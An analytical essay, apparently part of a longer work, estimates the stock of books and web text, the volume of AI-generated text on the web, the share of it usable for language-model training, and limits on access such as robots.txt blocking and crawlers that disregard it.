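Language models learn mainly from text, so the comparison bears on their training data only if recent *text* outweighs earlier text. Google published a count of the world's books the day after Schmidt spoke at Techonomy. Taycher (2010), in *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!*, put it at 129,864,880, treating different editions of *Hamlet* as separate books. Weinberger (2010) replied that nobody can pin the number down, because any definition of a book is arbitrary. Assuming an average of 100,000 words gives a rough total:

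129,864,880 books × 100,000 words ≈ 13 trillion words

13 trillion words ÷ 0.8 words per token ≈ 16 trillion tokens

At four bytes a token, this is 65 terabytes. Two other estimates are similar. The Berkeley researchers put the 19 million books and other print collections in the Library of Congress at ten terabytes, and at that rate 130 million books come to 68 terabytes. Gantz and colleagues described 161 exabytes as about three million times the information in all books ever written, which implies 54 terabytes, or 13 trillion tokens. History of Information quotes a much lower 2006 count by the writer Kevin Kelly of at least 32 million books, or about four trillion tokens on the same assumptions.

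People and machines now put out far more text in a year than all the books in history contain. A rough estimate of the text uploaded to the internet in 2024 is 180 to 500 trillion tokens, which is 11 to 31 times as much as in all those books. Uploads would still exceed books even if the total for books were ten times too low. All the books together hold about as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3.

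Books, however, are a small part of what people have written. The Berkeley figures for original printing in 2002 come to about eight trillion tokens as plain text, half as much as in all the books ever published. Office documents made up about 86% of the 2002 total and books about 2%. Text uploaded in earlier years also counts toward the earlier total. At a steady growth rate, one year's output can exceed that of all earlier years combined only if output more than doubles each year, and IDC's total for all data, including video, grew by only about 28%. The claim that one recent year produced more text than all earlier years combined is therefore very probably false.

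People have always talked far more than they have written, so recent uploads contain far fewer words than people have spoken over the whole of history, though nearly all of that speech is lost. Even at the low estimate of five exabytes, a transcript of all human speech would be 1.25 quintillion tokens, at least 2,500 times the text uploaded in 2024.

### Volume and knowledge

Some of the most valuable things people have made also add very little to byte counts. All of Shakespeare's plays and poems take up five megabytes, the same as one high-resolution photograph or eight seconds of streamed high-definition video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Racing Toward Yottabyte Information*. Edgar says the text of medieval manuscripts would take up a fraction of the space of one video of a laughing baby. Edgar adds that each handmade garment had a unique pattern, whereas an archive could store the pattern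 of a mass-produced garment once and discard the duplicates.

This objection is strong against claims about "all information", because the size of the historical record depends on how people choose to digitise it, and a woven cloth has no natural size in bytes. Klinkenborg went further, arguing that the pattern of autumn leaves in a field counts as information in the Berkeley sense only if somebody photographs it. The objection is much weaker against a claim limited to digital data, which has a definite size. People today also talk, weave and cook without recording it, so byte counts leave out much of the present as well as most of the past.

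Schmidt acknowledged that the new material was mostly messages and photographs sent between people, and MediaPost reported the contrast with material from a book or a library. The Berkeley researchers warned that they had measured the volume of information, not its quality or usefulness. Levine, in *where is the wisdom we have lost in information?*, accepted the figure of five exabytes for all speech but judged that the world's wisdom was growing modestly at best. Growth in the volume of data can't refute that judgement, because the added data could be new discoveries or duplicates. Bennett cites an estimate that as much as 90% of stored data is rubbish, including empty files and multiple copies.

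Text has the same problem. Marr's article includes a figure of about 103 million spam emails a minute, or some 54 trillion a year. Even at one token each, a year of spam would hold more than three times as many tokens as all the books ever published.

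## How much AI systems add to what is produced

Estimates of how much text AI systems produce differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because people count different things. The tokens a language model processes include both the text it is given and the text it generates. People publish only some of the generated text, and readers see only some of what people publish. Google announces how many tokens its models process, which is the largest of these quantities. Researchers who sample the web measure published text, which is a far smaller quantity.

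### Tokens processed and words generated

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 × 10^15) tokens a month. The figure had been about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion in May 2024, so it grew almost 50-fold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second.

Later figures cover only Google's APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses its models. Google said the APIs processed 7 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2025, and Pichai put the figure at 19 billion in May 2026. By October it was 32 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that API traffic had risen 40% in three months. At 32 billion tokens a minute, the APIs alone process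 about 1.4 quadrillion a month. A year earlier, all of Google's products together processed 1.3 quadrillion a month, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*.

Most of the tokens a model processes are probably not new writing. If all 3.2 quadrillion of Google's tokens were, its models would be writing about 85 trillion words a day. That would be close to the total for all the people on Earth, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated in February 2024 at about 100 trillion words a day.

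Many of the tokens that AI systems process are input. If someone gives a model a 50-page report at 1,250 tokens a page and asks for a 300-word summary, the model reads 62,500 tokens and writes about 375, so the summary is 0.6% of the total tokens. If the user asks a second question, the model normally has to read the report again.

Many of the tokens that models generate are intermediate reasoning, which newer models write out at length before they answer. Users see little of it. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Gemini Flash 2.5 used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. A change like that could raise Google's total 17-fold even if the number of requests and the length of the answers stayed the same. The total probably also includes images, audio and video, which Google doesn't list separately.

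The Decoder concluded that the total mostly reflects computing load and is a poor measure of how much people use the models. That was a fair reading of the 2025 figures, but it may be too dismissive of the growth since then. Pichai also said that daily requests to the Gemini app had grown more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, about as fast as the token total.

OpenAI has published a figure that comes closer to measuring new writing. In the same post of February 2024, Altman said that OpenAI's models generated about 100 billion words a day, or a thousandth of the human total. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly three times as many as in all the books ever published and between 9% and 25% of the text uploaded to the internet in 2024. If OpenAI's output has grown tenfold in the almost three years since, its models now generate about as much text in a year as the upper estimate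 for all uploads in 2024. Tenfold growth seems modest compared with the growth in Google's traffic, which rose 330-fold in two years.

### AI text on the public web

Most of what models generate stays in private chats, emails and code. To measure how much reaches the public web, researchers sample pages and run them through a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text. A detector can flag human writing as AI-written (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative).

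*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects a new one about once a month. The researchers used a detector called Open Pangram, which scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed such signs. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 35% did.

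Only 10% to 15% of the pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake. It agreed with Pangram's commercial detector on 96% of 62,370 pages, but two detectors that both classify nearly every page as human-written will agree on most pages by default. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61.

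Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and detector but got a much higher figure. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and ran a second detector on the pages that contained English. They then used a statistical model to correct for the detectors' errors. Pages from before 2022 showed how often the detectors flag human writing, and collections of known AI text showed how often they miss AI writing. For August 2026, the corrected share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text was about 24% overall, 33% for pages only in English, and 17% for pages with no English.

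*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only new articles. It averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026. The share of articles that were mostly AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 50% by early 2025, and has stayed there since. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the articles from before ChatGPT. On average, they missed under 2% of 6,000 test articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Those test articles were unedited, so the results don't show how well the detectors identify AI drafts that people have edited.

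*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new websites instead. The four researchers, from Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, used the archive's records to find pages as they were when first captured, for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each English page. By the first half of 2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The detector made no errors on test texts of more than 50 words, but each length band had only 20 AI and 20 human texts, so the test could easily have missed an error rate of a few per cent.

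| Researchers | What they sampled | Period | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
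| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites in English | first half of 2025 | 35% |

### Why the shares differ

Much of the spread in estimates arises because some cover all pages on the web and others cover only new ones. A snapshot of the web includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, so AI text makes up a smaller share of it than of new pages. Pew Research Center compares its 35% with the 35% from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is partly luck. Pew's figure covers pages from nearly four years that were still online in July 2026, while Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers sites that were new in early 2025.

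The share of AI text also depends on the kind of page. Graphite included only pages with article markup, which is code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. Publishers who want search traffic are probably more likely to add this markup, and they also have more reason to publish cheap text. By contrast, Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles in 1,500 American newspapers from summer 2025, which found AI use in only about 9%.

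Definitions also differ. Graphite counted an article only if most of it came from a model, while Visokay and colleagues included pages that a model had only edited. The highest figure in circulation, 74% of new pages, has the loosest definition, since it counts pages that "include" AI content. It comes from a report by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine text.

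None of this explains why Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages and Visokay and colleagues on 33%, with the same archive and the same main detector, a month apart. Missed AI text accounts for only a little of the gap. If a detector catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

The detector caught 72% of the texts in a standard collection of AI-written English. Correcting Pew's 10% for that detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1% gives 0.09/0.71, or about 13%.

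Page length may account for more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of the pages in the archive. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length. If the shorter pages contained no AI text, 33% of the longer ones would be about 19% of all pages. The rest of the gap may come from how the researchers set the detector. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, while Pew's flagged about 1%. Visokay and colleagues correct for this with a statistical model, but it depends heavily on one detector, because the second did hardly better than chance on real web pages. The true share for English pages of any age could plausibly be between a tenth and a third.

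All four studies also use Pangram's detectors, so a flaw in its method could distort every result in the same direction. The studies' most consistent finding is that the share was close to zero before ChatGPT and has risen a lot since.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether the share of AI text is still rising. Graphite found no growth in over a year, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took this as a sign that the feared takeover had not happened, though it added that many articles now mix human and AI writing. Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since January 2025. Both can be right, because if half of new articles come from models, AI's share of all existing pages will keep rising towards half as new pages accumulate. But a steady share of new articles wouldn't obviously make that rise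 faster, so AI text has probably also been spreading through pages that Graphite left out, such as those of shops and small firms.

AI text is much less common on the web's most prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many important sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which includes dog-walking services and hair salons. The top group holds only about 4% of pages, but somebody who followed links at random would spend about 30% of their time there. People therefore probably see AI text on the web less often than its share of pages suggests. Graphite reports that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, though it did not measure how many people read them.

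But people now read a lot of AI text that nobody publishes. Pichai says that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, have over 2.5 billion users a month. A typical Common Crawl snapshot has 1.6 billion pages with enough text to test for AI writing. If 24% of them contained AI text and each had 1,250 tokens, those pages would hold about half a trillion tokens. Google's models process more than 6,000 times as many in a month. Even if only one in a hundred of the tokens Google processes reached a reader as an answer, those answers would hold more than 60 times as many tokens as the pages with AI text.

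### The forecast of 90% by 2026

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the European police agency Europol published *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes. It cited experts who said that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. News outlets and consultants repeated the figure as Europol's own forecast.

The forecast was far too high, at least for text. Graphite's sample of new articles had the highest AI share of the four samples, at 50% in early 2026, and the estimates for English pages of any age run from 10% to 33%. A forecast that high for all online content was also nearly impossible from the start, because even if people had stopped publishing in 2022, AI systems would have had to publish nine times as much in four years as everything already online.

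Europol's report was about deepfakes, so its "content" included images, audio and video, which the web studies don't cover. The forecast would also be much more accurate if it were about text that models generate, including private chats and hidden reasoning, but "online content" normally means content that other people can find.

Newer versions of the forecast have a later date and a weaker condition. *Dream machine* (2026), a book about the creative economy, repeats a forecast that between 90% and 99% of online content will be AI-generated or AI-assisted by 2030. If the share that Visokay and colleagues measured kept rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would reach about 59% at the end of 2030. The forecast could still come true, because "AI-assisted" might cover any page whose author used a model to correct the grammar.

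### More songs than listeners, more papers than reviewers

AI-generated music makes up a large share of uploads to the streaming service Deezer but a small share of listening. Deezer (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. At three minutes each, one day's tracks would take about six months to play. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up well under 1% of all streams on Deezer. The share is low partly because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

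In science, the bottleneck is checking new work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly listed 1,665 submitted papers in November 2026 (*STOC 2027 Submissions*), while the two previous editions drew about 800. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

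Submissions doubled even though the committee had made submitting harder. It limits each author to five papers, publishes the list with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. It also lets authors and reviewers use AI. Many of the extra papers may well contain correct and important results, since AI systems solved a number of famous problems in the field that autumn. But reviewers have to read a paper to judge its results, and the number of expert reviewers is unlikely to have doubled in a year.

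### How much of it is new knowledge

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

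These manuscripts add to what people know in a way that 90,000 songs a day do not, because each of the 372 problems was a question that mathematicians had asked but not fully answered. About 45% of the manuscripts also came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics. The proofs in those roughly 325 manuscripts don't need a human referee to confirm them. Mathematicians still have to read them to learn why a result holds and what else follows from it, so here too people's time limits how fast new results become widely understood.

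The manuscripts add a negligible amount of text. If they average 30 pages, they total about 27 million tokens, which Google's APIs process in a twentieth of a second. The model must have generated far more text than that, including its attempts at the thousands of problems on which it made no progress. Token counts would include all of this text, whether or not it led to a result.

Ordinary AI text on the web is harder to judge. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar pages were in meaning and found that AI-written sites resembled one another 33% more than human-written ones did, so new AI pages probably cover a narrower range of content than the same number of new human pages. Pages did not become significantly easier to compress as the share of AI text grew, which they would have if the text within each page had become more repetitive. The researchers also had 50 people check factual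 claims from the pages and found no significant rise in errors as that share grew, though such a small check might have missed a modest effect in either direction. In a survey for the same study, about three quarters of American adults leaned towards thinking that false information was becoming more common.

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that models are smart because of what people put on the web without AI, and asked what would fuel models if people stopped creating knowledge independently. The mathematics manuscripts are a partial answer, because a model can add something true and new when its work can be reliably checked. Most web pages have no such check, and text that only restates earlier text may harm later models that train on it.

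AI has clearly strengthened premise 1, that people and machines produce content ever faster. It has probably doubled the output of some kinds of text, such as new articles, if people still write about as many as they would have without AI. Its effect on the total stock of public text is smaller. If 24% of web pages contain AI text and none of them replaced a page that a person would have written, the web is about a third larger than it would have been without AI. In practice many of them did replace one, so the actual increase is smaller. The amount people know has also grown, remarkably fast in some parts of mathematics, but that growth depends little on how many tokens are produced, and most of the added text probably contributes very little to it.

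## How much text is usable for training

Premise 2 of the argument from abundant data is that a language model can learn from much of the world's digital content. Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI have made the most detailed attempt to measure this usable content. The 2024 revision of their paper estimates how many tokens of public text people have written and how much of that text would help a model.

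### The text of the indexed web

The indexed web is the set of pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages and that the average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text. The full page is 10 to 20 times larger, because it also contains layout code and scripts that readers never see. At four bytes per token, the calculation is:

250 × 10^9 pages × 7,000 bytes = 1.75 × 10^15 bytes

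1.75 × 10^15 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published figure is higher, at 510 trillion, because they gave each quantity a range, drew values from those ranges many times, and took the median of the results instead of multiplying three best guesses. Their range for bytes per token runs from 2 to 5. Its midpoint is 3.5, or about 3.2 on the logarithmic scale they used, and both are below 4. Dividing by those midpoints gives 500 to 550 trillion tokens, so the lopsided range probably explains most of the difference.

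The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that uncertainty comes from the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

Common Crawl, the source of most open training datasets, held over 250 billion pages in 2024. Many were repeat captures, and only 75 billion addresses were distinct, so the total matches the estimate for Google's index only by coincidence. Counting each address once, at 7,000 bytes per page, gives 130 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a similar figure of over 100 trillion for the archive, which has since passed 300 billion pages.

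| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval | Size as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 | 0.5 petabytes |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 | 2 petabytes |
| Whole web, with private platforms and messages | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 | 12 petabytes |
| Images | 300 | none | not text |
| Video | 1,350 | none | not text |

### Private messages, pictures and film

The figure for the whole web comes from a separate calculation based on what internet users write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate from statistics on the major platforms that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They estimated uploads in earlier years by scaling this figure to the number of internet users, then added up all the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens, or about ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate.

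Most of that text is private. Facebook's three billion users produce about 10 trillion tokens a year, and Twitter and Instagram users together produce about 2 trillion. Meta's messaging apps, such as WhatsApp, carry 100 billion messages a day, which the paper estimates at 165 trillion tokens a year. These figures add up to nearly 180 trillion, the bottom of the range, and messages make up over 90% of that total.

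The figure for messages is probably too low. The average message in the paper's sample has 5.66 words, which the paper converts to 4.5 tokens. But a token is about 0.8 of a word, so 5.66 words are about 7 tokens, and the yearly total should be about 260 trillion tokens. The range for all uploads also seems to leave out email, because the paper estimates elsewhere that people receive 625 trillion tokens of unique email text a year, which is more than the top of that range.

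The calculation from internet users is therefore only a weak check on the estimate of 510 trillion. It confirms that the indexed web contains less text than people have written online in total, but a much larger or smaller estimate would also be consistent with that.

The paper estimates that ten years of photographs, at 30 text tokens each, amount to 300 trillion tokens. Its video estimate starts from YouTube, where users upload about a trillion seconds of footage a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads would be about 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. It then divides by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to include other sites, and reports a total of 1,350 trillion. Starting from 300 trillion would put the total at about 4,000 trillion.

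The total is far lower if the useful part of a video is mostly its speech. Villalobos and colleagues point out that speech supplies at most four or five tokens a second, which would give about 600 trillion tokens. They conclude that pictures and video are too scarce to change their results much. That seems sound for pictures, but for video it depends on how many tokens each second of video is worth, which nobody has established.

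### From raw text to an effective stock

Much of the indexed web is text that would not help a model, such as menus, spam and near-copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. They also account for training on the same text more than once, which experiments suggested could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Reaching the highest values would take an impractical number of passes through the data, so they capped the multiplier at 5. In their summary of the paper, they give a range of 2 to 5.

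Taking the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale roughly reproduces their result:

510 trillion × 20% ≈ 100 trillion tokens of usable text

100 trillion × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens of effective stock

The headline estimate of the effective stock is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of these are different tokens, nearly seven times the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. The rest is an allowance for training on them more than once.

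One actual dataset, FineWeb, fits the quality range fairly well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, built it by filtering 96 Common Crawl snapshots down to about 36 trillion tokens. Further cleaning, including the removal of duplicates, left 15 trillion tokens of English, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues report in *The FineWeb Datasets*. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, so its 130 trillion tokens should include about 58 trillion in English, of which Hugging Face kept about a quarter.

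### The size and growth of the index

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index from search results, because Google doesn't publish a usable count. If 1% of the pages in a large sample of the web contain a certain word, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Across 100 words of varying frequency, the median estimate was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion.

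The method depends on Google's result counts, which are unreliable. Google's ordinary web interface gives counts about half as high as its programming interface does for the same words, and Villalobos and colleagues used the higher ones. With the lower counts, the indexed web would hold about 250 trillion tokens. A 2024 article in their reference list puts Google's index at 400 billion documents, which would mean about 700 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. Both figures are well inside the 95% interval, so the interval is a better guide than the median.

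The growth rate is harder to establish. The same method, applied to different years, suggests that Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, although people keep making new pages. One reason may be link rot, which breaks between 2% and 16% of links a year as owners delete or move pages. Google may also hold its index to a fixed size by dropping the pages it values least, in which case the size of the index would be a poor measure of the web's growth.

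Other evidence suggests that the stock of text is growing slowly. The number of internet users rises by 2% to 4% a year, Wikipedia's page count by 2.6%, and the text on an average page by 2% to 4%. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people viewing content rather than writing it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of text grows by 0% to 10% a year. Even at 10%, it would grow from 510 trillion tokens in 2024 to only about 900 trillion in 2030. By contrast, IDC expects the world's yearly data output to grow by about 25% a year, which would nearly quadruple it over six years.

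According to one estimate, models had written or edited text on roughly a quarter of web pages by August 2026, so the stock of human text may be growing more slowly than the number of pages.

### What counts as quality

There is no standard measure of text quality. As a working definition, Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model. The share of text that counts as usable therefore depends on how researchers test the model.

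Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) shows how much the choice of filter matters. The researchers tried several filters on a dataset they had built from PDF files, training a small model of 1.67 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens for each comparison. The filters removed from 14% to 94% of the material. The best filter was among the strictest and favoured text suitable for teaching schoolchildren. A newer filter that favoured advanced material removed 80%, but the resulting model was hardly better than one trained on unfiltered text.

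Hugging Face suggests that this happened because none of its tests required expert knowledge. If so, the text that a school-level filter discards could be much more valuable to developers who want a model to do research. Filtered datasets can also contain a lot of odd material. One of the largest English sources in FinePDFs is a website with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records.

Estimates of usable text have changed more because researchers revised what counts as quality than because they learned more about the size of the web. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, because they assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold.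 Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five. Together, these revisions raised the estimate at least tenfold in two years because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text.

The range of 10% to 40% may still be too cautious. In one of the two studies behind it, filtering removed only about 30% of a web dataset, leaving about 70%. In the other, ordinary cleaning reduced the raw text to a fifth of its size, and the best model was trained on half of what remained, or a tenth of the raw text. The studies measured against different starting points, so the paper's range is more a judgement than a calculation.

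### A third of a second of output

The 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web take up very little space compared with everything people and machines produce. Larini gives IDC's figure of 6.9 petabytes a second for 2025:

510 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 2.04 × 10^15 bytes, or about 2 petabytes

2.04 petabytes ÷ 6.9 petabytes per second ≈ 0.3 seconds

The world therefore takes about a third of a second to produce as many bytes as the plain text of the whole indexed web contains. If private platforms and messages are included, it takes 1.8 seconds.

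That comparison is between text that people built up over decades and data from a single year. Comparing yearly amounts gives a similar result. People uploaded between 0.7 and 2 petabytes of text in 2024, which is less than a hundred-millionth of IDC's 2025 total of 218 million petabytes. Only a tenth of IDC's total is original data, and the uploaded text is less than a ten-millionth of that.

Copies make up most of the rest, and most of the original data is pictures, sound and readings from sensors and other instruments. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that genetic sequencing alone would produce 2 to 40 exabytes a year by 2025, at least a thousand times the plain text of the indexed web. Nobody has shown that a language model learns anything useful about language from such data.

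Premise 2 is therefore false if "much" means a large share of the bytes. But the share matters less to a developer than the number of usable tokens, and 100 trillion is a lot. Text is so compact that even a tiny fraction of the world's output is far more than anyone could read. The main problem for the argument from abundant data is that the number of usable tokens hardly depends on how many zettabytes the world produces. If cameras recorded twice as much footage next year, the stock of text would stay the same.

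### PDFs and library books

The estimate accounts poorly for PDF files because it takes the average amount of text per page from Common Crawl, which consists almost entirely of ordinary web pages. PDFs are only about 0.6% of the files in recent crawls, but they tend to be long documents such as reports, manuals and scientific papers. Until March 2025, Common Crawl also kept only the first megabyte of each file.

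To measure how much text was lost to that limit, Foppiano (2026) of the Common Crawl Foundation, in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, compared the stored fragments of PDFs from a 2021 crawl with the complete originals. The limit had truncated only 23% of the 7.9 million documents, but those documents held 63% of the text. Two standard programs could recover very little from the fragments, so 55% to 62% of all the text was lost. The current limit of five megabytes would still truncate documents holding 30% of the text.

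To build FinePDFs, Hugging Face tried to download 303 million incomplete PDFs again from their original addresses. It recovered only 162 million, with less success for older crawls because many of their links were dead. Even complete PDFs are hard to use because the format stores instructions for drawing a page, not sentences in order. Scanned documents also need software that recognises letters in an image, and this software sometimes generated fluent paragraphs for blank pages.

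The researchers removed over 66% of their initial collection, leaving more than three trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. In their tests, models trained on the PDF text did about as well as models trained on a leading set of filtered web pages, and models trained on a mixture of the two did better. PDFs are therefore a useful additional source of text, which developers had mostly ignored.

PDFs don't change the overall estimate much, though. Foppiano counts about 4.3 trillion PDF tokens in one open collection, some of which may be duplicates because it combines two datasets. If PDFs are as common in the rest of the indexed web as in Common Crawl, the indexed web would contain about four times that, or 17 trillion tokens. That would add about a sixth to the 100 trillion tokens of usable text. PDFs make up a larger share of the text in some parts of the web, such as the German academic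 websites in *RefinedGAW* (2026), where they account for 9% of the documents and 27% of the tokens.

The estimate also misses most digitised library books, since few of them are on ordinary web pages. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned for Harvard's library. The collection covers more than 250 languages, and at least 60% of it dates from 1820 to 1920. It holds 242 billion tokens, less than a sixtieth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.

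These volumes average about 246,000 tokens. At that length, the 130 million books Google counted in 2010 would hold about 32 trillion tokens, twice the estimate based on 100,000 words per book. Harvard's volumes are probably longer than average because they include other bound material, and older text in many languages takes more tokens per word. Depending on the average length, all the world's books would add between a sixth and a third to the stock of usable text. Most of that text would presumably pass a quality filter, but many of the books are still under copyright.

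### Scarcity by language

The worldwide total is split very unevenly between languages. The web-statistics firm W3Techs finds that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*). If those shares held for tokens, the indexed web would contain about 250 trillion tokens of English but fewer than 7 trillion of Chinese. If a fifth of the Chinese text survived quality filtering, little more than a trillion tokens would remain, under a tenth of Llama 3's training set.

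The true figure could be several times higher, because nobody has a reliable measure of how much of the web is in each language. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of the English share that range from 20% to 59%. But developers do run short of text in some languages. When Hugging Face tested its most strictly filtered PDFs, it didn't have enough Arabic or Chinese text for a training run of 99 billion tokens.

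People in China write an enormous amount, but much of it is inside apps. Stan reports that WeChat, a messaging app, and Douyin, a video app, do not share their data with other developers. The shortage is therefore partly due to a lack of access (see premise 3). The more models can transfer what they learn from one language to another, the less the shortage matters, because Chinese developers can also train on English text.

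The Chinese government has made data supply a national priority. In June 2026 its National Data Administration issued a plan to build datasets for AI across the economy by the end of 2028. Chen (2026) reports in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* that analysts see language data as a "more winnable" contest for China than advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts.

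The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) mostly concerns data other than Chinese text, although news reports have presented it as a response to the shortage of such text. The draft that preceded the final version lists fields such as manufacturing, healthcare, farming and self-driving vehicles. It covers text, code, images, audio, video, scientific data and recordings of robots interacting with the physical world. Its proposals include training specialists to label data and creating a market in which companies buy and sell datasets.

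The amount of data China has collected also suggests that little of it is text. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) reports that these datasets held over 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up more than 60% in three months. That is over 750 times the plain text of the indexed web. If even 1% of the data were plain text, that text would amount to about 3,900 trillion tokens, more than Villalobos and colleagues estimate for everything on the web, including private messages. The datasets could help China build robots and factory systems, but their size is not evidence that Chinese developers will have much more text to train on.

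## Blocking, licensing and copyright limits on training data

Text on a public web page can still be unavailable to an AI developer. Its owner can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The owner can also block them or charge for access, and copyright law may support those decisions. Premise 3, that developers can obtain the material a model could learn from, therefore depends on website owners and judges as well as on how much text exists.

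### What robots.txt can and cannot do

The oldest blocking tool is robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. It lists crawlers by name and gives rules for each. To block GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, a site owner writes "User-agent: GPTBot" on one line and "Disallow: /" on the next, where the slash stands for the whole site. A compliant crawler reads this file first and leaves if the rules exclude it.

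Nothing forces a crawler to obey a site's robots.txt file. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the rules in this file on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. A crawler can also give a false name. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, the network company Cloudflare documented the AI search firm Perplexity doing this in August 2025 on sites that had excluded its declared crawler.

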